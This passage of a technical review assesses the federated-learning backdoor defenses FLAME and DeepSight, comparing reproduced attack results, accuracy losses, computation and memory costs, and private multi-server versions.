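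The 3DFed paper also has problems. Nguyen and colleagues note that it does not report main-task accuracy under FLAME, so readers cannot tell whether the attacked models were still useful. The error that Dao and colleagues found in 3DFed's version of DeepSight makes the paper's claim about that defense unreliable. The error doesn't directly affect the FLAME results, but it is a reason to try to reproduce them, and the reruns never came close to 96%.

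It is unclear why the same attack code gave 99.9% in one laboratory and 53.9% in another. Nguyen and colleagues don't say whether they used the version of FLAME that came with the attack code or their own. If they used their own, a difference between the two versions might explain the gap. In the reruns, FLAME stopped 3DFed in some settings and only weakened it in others.

The attack on federated graph neural networks was tested only against FLAME's clustering, and its designers later corrected their claim. Nguyen and colleagues do not report rerunning the attack, so the dispute is not evidence for or against the full defense.

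### Independent results from BackFed

Dao and colleagues tested FLAME and DeepSight on CIFAR-10. Their attacker is weaker than the one Nguyen and colleagues assume, because it doesn't know the honest clients or how the server combines updates. It controls 10% of clients. Whenever the server selects one of them, that client poisons 20 of the 64 images in every training batch. The attack starts after the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds.

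The table gives average backdoor accuracy over the last 30 of these rounds. "Clipping only" is a separate defense that limits the length of updates and has no filter. A3FL, like IBA, adapts the trigger to the current global model.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Clipping only | FLAME | DeepSight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 48.9% | 84.2% | 68.2% |
| Split trigger | 37.8% | 9.5% | 49.6% | 24.3% |
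| Edge-case | 46.6% | 46.8% | 58.0% | 49.7% |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 90.0% | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| IBA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

FLAME did worse than no defense against four of the five attacks and no better against the fifth. DeepSight helped against the split-trigger attack, made the fixed-pattern attack more effective, and made little difference against the other attacks.

The filter is a likely cause of FLAME's poor results, since it removed honest models more often than poisoned ones in these tests. But Dao and colleagues do not say whether their version of FLAME included clipping and noise. They also warn that their code may contain errors, and give FLAME's sensitivity to clustering settings as an example. If they left out clipping and noise, the FLAME column measures only the filter, and the clipping-only column is the better guide to what clipping can do. That column shows a large reduction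 for the split trigger, small ones for the fixed pattern and A3FL, and none for the other two attacks.

IBA's triggers made the CIFAR-10 model give the attacker's answer on up to 60% of images before any client had sent a poisoned update, because they exploit weaknesses that honest training leaves in the model. Filtering, clipping or repairing individual updates cannot remove weaknesses that poisoned updates did not introduce, so much of IBA's success is weak evidence about how well FLAME or DeepSight works.

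How much DeepSight's filter leaves for clipping to handle depends heavily on the dataset:

| Attack | Poisoned models removed, CIFAR-10 | Poisoned models removed, FEMNIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed pattern | 10.4% | 93.7% |
| Split trigger | 16.6% | 93.7% |
| Edge-case | 7.7% | 56.7% |
| A3FL | 2.7% | 93.7% |
| IBA | 1.2% | 31.4% |

FEMNIST has 62 classes, and its tests use 30 clients per round instead of 10. Both probably help, because DeepSight's count of common labels distinguishes clients poorly when there are only ten labels, and larger rounds give the clustering more models to compare.

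Dao and colleagues also found problems in attack research: most attack code adds the trigger after preprocessing, although a real attacker can alter only the image itself. A3FL's official code contained another error, and the attack became much less effective once they corrected it. In the 2026 version of their paper, they say such bugs inflated the reported performance of several attacks. They also found that most attacks need so much training time that a server could block them by enforcing a deadline. High published backdoor accuracy therefore doesn't always mean that an attack is a practical threat.

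### One long update or many ordinary ones

The main results so far are hard to compare because the tests differ in several ways at once:

| Test of FLAME | Dataset | Malicious share | All three steps? | Backdoor accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lightly poisoned data, Nguyen and colleagues | Device traffic | 40% | yes | 0% |
| One class per client, Nguyen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20% | yes | 0% |
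| 3DFed, Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, MNIST, Tiny-ImageNet | – | disputed | 96–99.9% |
| 3DFed rerun, Nguyen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | – | yes | 9.9–53.9% |
| 3DFed rerun, Nguyen and colleagues | MNIST | – | yes | 19.1–29.2% |
| 3DFed rerun, Nguyen and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | – | yes | about 0.6% |
| Five attacks, Dao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10% of all clients | not stated | 49.6–100% |

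(The reply to 3DFed does not give the malicious share.)

The malicious share clearly does not explain the pattern, since FLAME reached 0% with 40% of clients malicious and failed with 10%. The timing of the attack probably explains more. Dao and colleagues also tested an attack in which all the malicious clients take part in a single round and greatly lengthen their updates. They used the same fixed-pattern trigger as in the repeated attack:

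| Dataset and attack | Plain averaging | Clipping only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, one round with long updates | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, repeated over 300 rounds | 58.2% | 48.9% |
| FEMNIST, one round with long updates | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| FEMNIST, repeated over 300 rounds | 65.2% | 66.9% |

Clipping stopped the single-round attack almost completely but did little against the repeated one. This is expected, because clipping removes the advantage of sending a long update but leaves updates of ordinary length nearly unchanged. An attacker who can take part in hundreds of rounds does not need long updates.

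The difference affects what FLAME's main results show. Nguyen and colleagues ran each attack with the settings of the paper that introduced it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced constrain-and-scale in experiments that Dao and colleagues class as single-round attacks with lengthened updates. If FLAME's tests followed that pattern, the 0% on CIFAR-10 mostly shows that clipping defeats long updates. That would also explain how FLAME succeeded there even though its filter did little better than chance. The same may be true of DeepSight's success on CIFAR-10, which also depended on clipping.

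Clipping may make a backdoor fade sooner even when it doesn't prevent it. On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy for the fixed pattern stayed above 50% for 263 rounds after the attack ended under plain averaging, but for only 127 rounds with clipping. Clipping didn't have this effect on FEMNIST, where the backdoor lasted 48 rounds without it and 51 with it.

### Small rounds get less protection from noise

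FLAME's noise depends on the length of a typical update but not on how many updates the server averages, whereas a single attacker's influence shrinks as that number grows. If the server admits L models, one poisoned update of length S moves the global model by S/L, which is 1/(λL) times as large as the noise in the same direction.

| Setting | λ | Models admitted | Attacker's push divided by noise |
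| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Device traffic, large round | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| Images, large round | 0.001 | 100 | 10 |
| Images, small round | 0.001 | 6 | 167 |

The last row describes a round of 10 clients in which the filter admits the smallest possible majority, as it seems to have done in Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. Even with the full defense, one attacker's push would be far larger than the noise.

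The gap widens when the attack is repeated over many rounds. Pushes in a constant direction add up in proportion to the number of rounds, while independent random noise grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 rounds with one attacker in each, the ratio in the last row would be ten times as high, or about 1,700. In practice, honest clients' training would undo part of the attacker's push between rounds, and the direction of the push would vary somewhat.

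A backdoor does not always survive when the ratio is high. FLAME passed the device-traffic test, where the ratio was as high as 67. But a high ratio means that results from rounds of 100 or 200 clients may not carry over to rounds of 10, and Nguyen and colleagues used those larger rounds in most of the tests whose size they report. A server with small rounds could raise λ to compensate, but this would lower main-task accuracy somewhat.

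### Converged models and varied data

Nguyen and colleagues emphasize convergence more. As the model converges, honest updates get shorter, so the clipping bound falls and each attacker can move the model less in a round. This fits the CIFAR-10 reruns of 3DFed, where backdoor accuracy dropped from 53.9% to 9.9% with longer training, but not the MNIST reruns. Dao and colleagues also began their attacks after convergence, and the clipping-only defense failed to stop most of them. A backdoor may need more poisoned rounds to take hold in a converged model, which would protect the model against a short attack but not a long one.

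Differences between clients' data seem to matter more. All of FLAME's steps together stopped Xu, Zhang and Hu's disguised attack with IID data but not with non-IID data. The unofficial implementation on GitHub still worked with non-IID data against a basic attack that does not try to imitate honest updates, so uneven data alone is not enough to defeat the defense. Clipping and noise seem to fail when poisoned updates resemble honest ones and also make up a large part of what the filter admits. Both conditions are more likely when honest clients' data varies.

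Knowing the defense helps an attacker, but the results do not suggest that it is essential. With non-IID data, Xu, Zhang and Hu's malicious clients could use only their own data to estimate what honest updates look like, yet they did about as well as Fenaux and colleagues' attacker, who sees every honest update.

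## What the defense costs in accuracy, computation and privacy

In every round, whether or not anyone attacks, a server that uses FLAME discards some honest clients' updates, scales down many of the updates it keeps, and compares every client's model with every other client's. To make these comparisons, the server has to see each client's model, which many federated systems try to prevent.

### Main-task accuracy under attack

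Nguyen and colleagues write that FLAME lowers main-task accuracy by less than 0.4% in all their experiments. These are their figures:

| Attack and dataset | No attack | Attack, no defense | Attack, FLAME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constrain-and-scale, Reddit | 22.7% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| Constrain-and-scale, CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| Constrain-and-scale, device traffic | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
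| Distributed backdoor, CIFAR-10 | – | 57.4% | 76.2% |
| Edge-case, CIFAR-10 | – | 84.3% | 79.3% |
| Projected gradient descent, CIFAR-10 | – | 68.8% | 65.1% |

The claim is about right for the constrain-and-scale attack, where FLAME's models are 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points less accurate than clean ones. On Reddit, 0.4 points is almost 2% of the words that a clean model predicts correctly. But accuracy fell by 5.0 points under the edge-case attack and by 3.7 points under the projected gradient descent attack. An earlier version of the paper makes the same claim about a table without these two attacks, so the claim may not have been updated when they were added.

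The last two columns mix two effects. Some attacks damage the model's ordinary predictions, and a defense that stops them restores part of the lost accuracy. This probably explains the gain of almost 19 points against the distributed attack. The defense also lowers accuracy itself, which is visible when the attack does less damage. We can't separate the two effects in the last three rows because they have no clean baseline.

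FLAME preserved main-task accuracy much better than clipping and noise without a filter, which reduced it to 18.9% on Reddit, 78.9% on CIFAR-10 and 82.3% on device traffic. Krum's accuracy was even lower on Reddit (9.6%) and CIFAR-10 (56.7%). These results support the idea that a filter lets the server add less noise, although the defenses also differed in how they set the clipping bound.

### Accuracy and speed without an attacker

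The defense's effect on training is easier to isolate when every client is honest. Nguyen and colleagues compared training with and without FLAME under this condition for six types of household device, starting from random weights. To reach 99% of the accuracy achieved without it, FLAME needed an average of 1.67 extra rounds and a maximum of four.

The six devices needed an average of 1.67 extra rounds, or ten in total. If one needed four, the other five needed six between them, so the delay was small for every device. But device traffic is an easy task on which models reach almost 100% accuracy. The test doesn't show how much longer the word predictor, which trains for 5,000 rounds, would take if the server dropped many of its clients from the start.

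Dao and colleagues trained models from scratch with each defense and no attacker. Their results on the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, averaged over the last 30 rounds, include the following:

| Defense | Main-task accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 74.8% |
| DeepSight | 73.7% |
| Clipping only | 73.3% |
| FLAME | 72.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 72.5% |
| Median of each weight | 54.1% |

FLAME lowered accuracy by 2.2 points and DeepSight by 1.1, even though FLAME wrongly dropped 39.3% of the models from honest clients and DeepSight 25.6%. Dropping a large share of the clients therefore reduces average accuracy surprisingly little.

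The multi-Krum result suggests that even these small losses are uncertain. Multi-Krum averages the updates closest to their neighbors, and in this benchmark the server is given the number of malicious updates to leave out. With no attackers, multi-Krum leaves out none, as its 0% false-alarm rate confirms. It should therefore match plain averaging, but its accuracy was 2.3 points lower. If the implementation works as described, chance or some difference in the setup can produce a gap as large as FLAME's.

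Taking the median of each weight stopped constrain-and-scale attacks completely, as FLAME did. But when clients' data differed, the median lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, far more than FLAME did.

Other independent results on CIFAR-10 vary. FLAME lost about 1.5 points of accuracy with the unofficial GitHub code, and it was more than ten points less accurate than CLIP-Fed in Gai and colleagues' tests. A loss of one or two points seems typical of the milder tests, but FLAME's "less than 0.4%" does not hold for other datasets and implementations.

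### Who bears the loss

The average loss in accuracy can be small even when a few people lose a lot. If every writer in FEMNIST had the same number of test samples, an average loss of 2.2 points could mean that every writer lost 2.2 points, or that a tenth of them lost 22 points and the rest lost nothing.

The number of clients excluded from the model depends on whether the filter rejects the same ones each time. In Nguyen and colleagues' Reddit setup, the server draws 100 of 80,000 clients in each of 5,000 rounds, so each client takes part about six times. This example assumes that FLAME ran throughout and rejected 39% of honest clients per round, as it seems to have done in the Reddit test. If it rejected them at random, the probability of rejecting a given client all six times would be 0.39⁶, or about 0.35%, and fewer than 300 clients would never contribute to the model. That number would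 rise to about 31,000 if the filter always rejected the same kinds of client.

Real data probably fall between these extremes. A client whose user writes in a rare dialect will send unusual updates every round, while a client near the edge of the majority cluster may fall inside it in one round and outside it in the next.

Nguyen et al. and Dao et al. report accuracy averaged over all the test data, so their figures don't show whether the model works worse for some clients. The server could check this with little extra work by counting how often it rejects each client's updates and asking clients to report the model's accuracy on their own data.

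### The cost of comparing every pair

For n clients there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The cosine distance between two models with p weights takes about p multiplications, plus another p per client for the lengths, which is a small addition when there are many clients. The total is therefore about

n(n − 1)/2 · p

Doubling the number of weights doubles the work, while doubling the number of clients roughly quadruples it. The server also has to keep every model until the last client has reported. The table assumes four bytes per weight:

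| Clients | Weights per model | Pairs | Multiplications | Memory for all models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20 million | 4,950 | 10¹¹ | 8 GB |
| 1,000 | 20 million | 499,500 | 10¹³ | 80 GB |
| 100 | 1 billion | 4,950 | 5 × 10¹² | 400 GB |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 499,500 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 4,000 GB |

A modern graphics processor can do tens of trillions of multiplications per second, so even the last row would take it less than a minute if the data arrived fast enough. Memory is a harder problem than arithmetic. With plain averaging, the server can add each update to a running total as it arrives and then delete the update. For a billion weights, the total takes up 4 GB however many clients there are. FLAME's server must store all the models, although it can compute the distances block by block and so doesn't need them all in fast memory at once.

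In an earlier version of Nguyen and colleagues' paper, computing the cosine distances for 100 clients took 213 seconds with the 20-million-weight word predictor, 2.7 seconds with the image model and 1.1 seconds with the device-traffic model. Clustering with HDBSCAN took 0.005 seconds in each case, a negligible share of the computation time.

The growth in running time with the number of clients fits the formula closely. Going from 10 clients to 100 multiplies the number of pairs by 110, and the word predictor's time rose by a factor of 112. But time grew faster with model size than the formula implies. The word predictor has about seven times as many weights as the image model but took 80 times as long. It took 213 seconds, so the server was doing fewer than half a billion multiplications per second, which is slow even for an ordinary processor. The server may have spent most of that time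 moving 8 GB of weights, and a better program would probably be much faster.

The whole defense, including clipping and averaging, took about 252 seconds per round for the word predictor, which adds up to about 15 days over 5,000 rounds.

Dao and colleagues timed several defenses with smaller models and 30 clients per round. FoolsGold, which also computes a cosine similarity for every pair of updates, took 0.58 seconds per round and plain averaging took 0.35 seconds, so the comparison adds little time at this scale.

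### DeepSight's extra passes

DeepSight needs very little computation for its cosine distances because it compares only the output layer's biases. Even for a word predictor with 50,000 possible answers, it does 400 times fewer multiplications than FLAME.

Its main cost is the three sets of 20,000 random inputs. With 100 clients, running them through the global model and every client model requires

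3 · 20,000 · (100 + 1) ≈ 6 million

passes through a network. If each pass uses every weight once, a model with 20 million weights needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, or 1,200 times as many as FLAME's distances. The true ratio depends on the type of network. A word predictor only looks up many of its weights in a table, which makes a pass cheaper, whereas an image model applies the same weights to many parts of a picture.

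DeepSight's computation grows in proportion to the number of clients, while FLAME's grows with the square of that number, so FLAME eventually needs more. On the same assumption about passes, this happens at about 120,000 clients per round, far more than any of the tests used. At ordinary scales, DeepSight keeps more honest clients than FLAME but needs more computation. The work of processing its random inputs is easy to divide among several machines, because each client model can be run on them separately.

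### Why secure aggregation hides what the filter needs

These defenses need to see individual models, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. It usually hides each client's model with a random mask. For example, two clients with the values 4 and 6 might agree on the random number 37, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The server receives 41 and −31. It can't work out either client's value from these numbers, but the masks cancel when it adds them, so it still gets the correct sum of 10.

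The sum of the client updates is enough to compute their average, but not the distances between them. If three updates add up to (3, 3), all three clients may have sent (1, 1), in which case every cosine distance is 0. Alternatively, two clients may have sent (1, 0) and the third (1, 3), which is at a cosine distance of 0.68 from the other two. The server can't distinguish these cases from the sum, although a filter should treat them very differently.

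Clipping is easier to combine with keeping updates secret. Yordanov describes RoFL, a system in which each client proves cryptographically that its masked update is no longer than a given bound, without revealing the update. This limits how far one client can move the model, but the proof doesn't cover direction, so a poisoned update of ordinary length passes the check.

### FLAME on two servers

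Nguyen and colleagues designed a private version of FLAME that keeps the pairwise comparison but hides the models. It replaces the single server with two, A and B, which separate organizations run. A round works as follows:

1. Each client splits every weight into two random-looking numbers, called shares, that add up to the weight. It sends one share to A and the other to B.
2. The servers jointly compute all the cosine distances. Each ends up with a share of every distance, and neither learns the distance itself.
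3. They run DBSCAN on the shared distances with different radii until one cluster has exactly half the clients plus one, and then reveal which clients are in it.
4. They compute the lengths of the updates, find the median and clip the admitted models, still working on shares.
5. Each server adds up its shares of the clipped models. B sends its total to A, which reconstructs the sum, divides it by the number of admitted clients, adds the noise and sends the new global model to the clients.

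A small example shows why comparing takes so much more work than adding. Suppose the servers count modulo 100, so that 107 becomes 7. One client splits the weight 7 into 62 for server A and 45 for server B, and another splits 5 into 91 for A and 14 for B. To add the weights, A computes 62 + 91 = 53 and B computes 45 + 14 = 59. These add up to 112, or 12, which is the correct sum, and the servers did not have to communicate until the end.

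To multiply the weights, servers A and B need to compute (62 + 45) · (91 + 14). This includes the products 62 · 14 and 45 · 91, each of which combines a number only A knows with one only B knows. The servers can compute these products safely using random numbers prepared in advance, but they have to exchange messages for every multiplication. FLAME's distances need about 10¹¹ multiplications for the word predictor with 100 clients. The servers exchanged 9,598 GB to compute them, or roughly 100 bytes per multiplication.

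The private version replaces HDBSCAN with DBSCAN because of the same difficulty. HDBSCAN needs the shortest link at each step of building its spanning tree, and servers that can't see the distances have to compare the candidates under encryption to find it. With DBSCAN, they only need to compare each distance with one radius, though they repeat this for every radius they try.

This simplification also excludes some honest clients. Because the search stops at the smallest possible majority, the private version always drops 49 of 100 clients, even if the rest are all similar. On device traffic it dropped 24 honest clients, compared with 17 for ordinary FLAME. Main-task accuracy was 0.1 to 0.2 points lower than with ordinary FLAME on all three main datasets, and backdoor accuracy was still 0%.

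### Six hours per round

The earlier version of the paper also breaks down the cost of the private system. The totals below are for 100 clients, on two servers in the same local network:

| Model | One server | Two servers | Slowdown | Data between servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word predictor | 252 s | 22,082 s | 88 times | 10,237 GB |
| Image model | 8.6 s | 2,568 s | 300 times | 756 GB |
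| Device traffic | 2.1 s | 877 s | 417 times | 341 GB |

Nguyen and colleagues report a slowdown of up to three orders of magnitude. This matches the result for the device-traffic model with 10 clients, which took 108 seconds instead of 0.07. The word predictor has the smallest slowdown in the table only because its ordinary version was already slow.

FLAME describes six hours per round as acceptable because a server has to wait for phones to become available anyway. But the word predictor trains for 5,000 rounds, which at 22,082 seconds each would take three and a half years, not counting the clients' own training. The private version is more realistic for a small model, or for a group of hospitals that needs only a few dozen rounds. If the running time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a billion weights would need about 12 days per round for the cosine distances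 alone.

Clients also send and receive more data. Each uploads two shares instead of one model, and every number takes 64 bits instead of 32, so the upload is four times as large. The download doubles. For the word predictor, a client's total traffic rises from 160 MB to 480 MB per round.

This privacy is limited, because both servers learn which clients the filter rejected, and therefore whose models were unusual, even though the models themselves stay hidden. The servers must also follow the protocol and keep their shares separate, because combining the shares would let them reconstruct every model. Nguyen and colleagues rely on privacy law and the companies' concern for their reputation to prevent this.

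The private system may also be less secure than ordinary FLAME. As the earlier version describes it, the private system sets the clipping bound to the median length of the accepted updates only, so it lacks ordinary FLAME's protection against attackers who get past the filter.

### Protection against servers that cheat

Yordanov's bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology drops the assumption that the servers follow the protocol. Every share comes with an authentication code that depends on a secret key. A server that changes its share has to guess the matching code without knowing the key, and its chance of success is about one in 2⁶⁴. The protection holds as long as at least one server is honest.

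Yordanov measured the following costs for models with 100,000 weights:

| Clients | Total time | Time for cosine distances | Data sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6.4 s | 1.5 s | 0.4 GB |
| 20 | 13.9 s | 6.7 s | 1.4 GB |
| 30 | 24.3 s | 14.8 s | 3.1 GB |
| 40 | 38.7 s | 27.0 s | 5.4 GB |
| 50 | 55.0 s | 41.1 s | 8.3 GB |

Computing the distances accounts for less than a quarter of the time with 10 clients, but with 50 it accounts for three quarters of the time and 97% of the data. Clipping and noise add little by comparison. Adding the noise takes about a tenth of a second, partly because Yordanov approximates the normal distribution by summing 12 uniformly distributed random numbers, which is easy to do on shares.

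Yordanov built this version on AlphaFL, which also protects against cheating servers but checks only the size of updates. With 40 clients, a round of AlphaFL took 8.8 seconds and sent 0.15 GB. With FLAME's defenses added, a round therefore takes more than four times as long and sends about 37 times as much data.

These times are far shorter than six hours, but the models are much smaller. A model with 100,000 weights is less than a quarter of the size of the smallest network in FLAME's tests. Scaled up to 100 clients and 20 million weights, Yordanov's 41 seconds would become about nine hours for the distances alone, compared with just under six in Nguyen and colleagues' system. The comparison is rough because the machines differed and Yordanov ran everything on one laptop with a simulated fast network. The measurements also leave out most of the work of preparing random numbers in advance,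 which is the most demanding part of this type of protocol. The data sent for the distances grows exactly with the square of the number of clients, which suggests that the program computes each distance twice. If so, computing each distance once would roughly halve the work.

Yordanov also tried a faster "leaky" version that reveals the distances and the lengths of the updates but not the updates themselves. It saved less than two seconds out of 55, because the servers still had to compute the distances before revealing them. The leak can be serious if a server colludes with a client, because the server then has access to that client's update and the distances reveal how closely every other client's update resembles it. Yordanov concludes that the time saved isn't worth the risk.

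### Cheaper ways to compare in private

Some systems move the comparison into trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that the server's owner should not be able to read. Yordanov names SRFL and FLAIRS as examples. They run at close to normal speed, but clients have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer instead of two separate organizations. Yordanov suggests having trusted hardware compute the distances and the cryptographic protocol do the rest.

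The servers could also compare less, using a sample of the pairs, a few selected layers or a compressed version of each model. With 1% of the weights, computing the distances would take about a hundredth as long, cutting the word predictor's time for this step from almost six hours to about three and a half minutes. An attacker who knew which layers the servers compared could try to put the backdoor in the others. The servers could make this harder by choosing the weights at random after the clients have sent their models, though a small sample might then miss a backdoor that depends on only a few weights.
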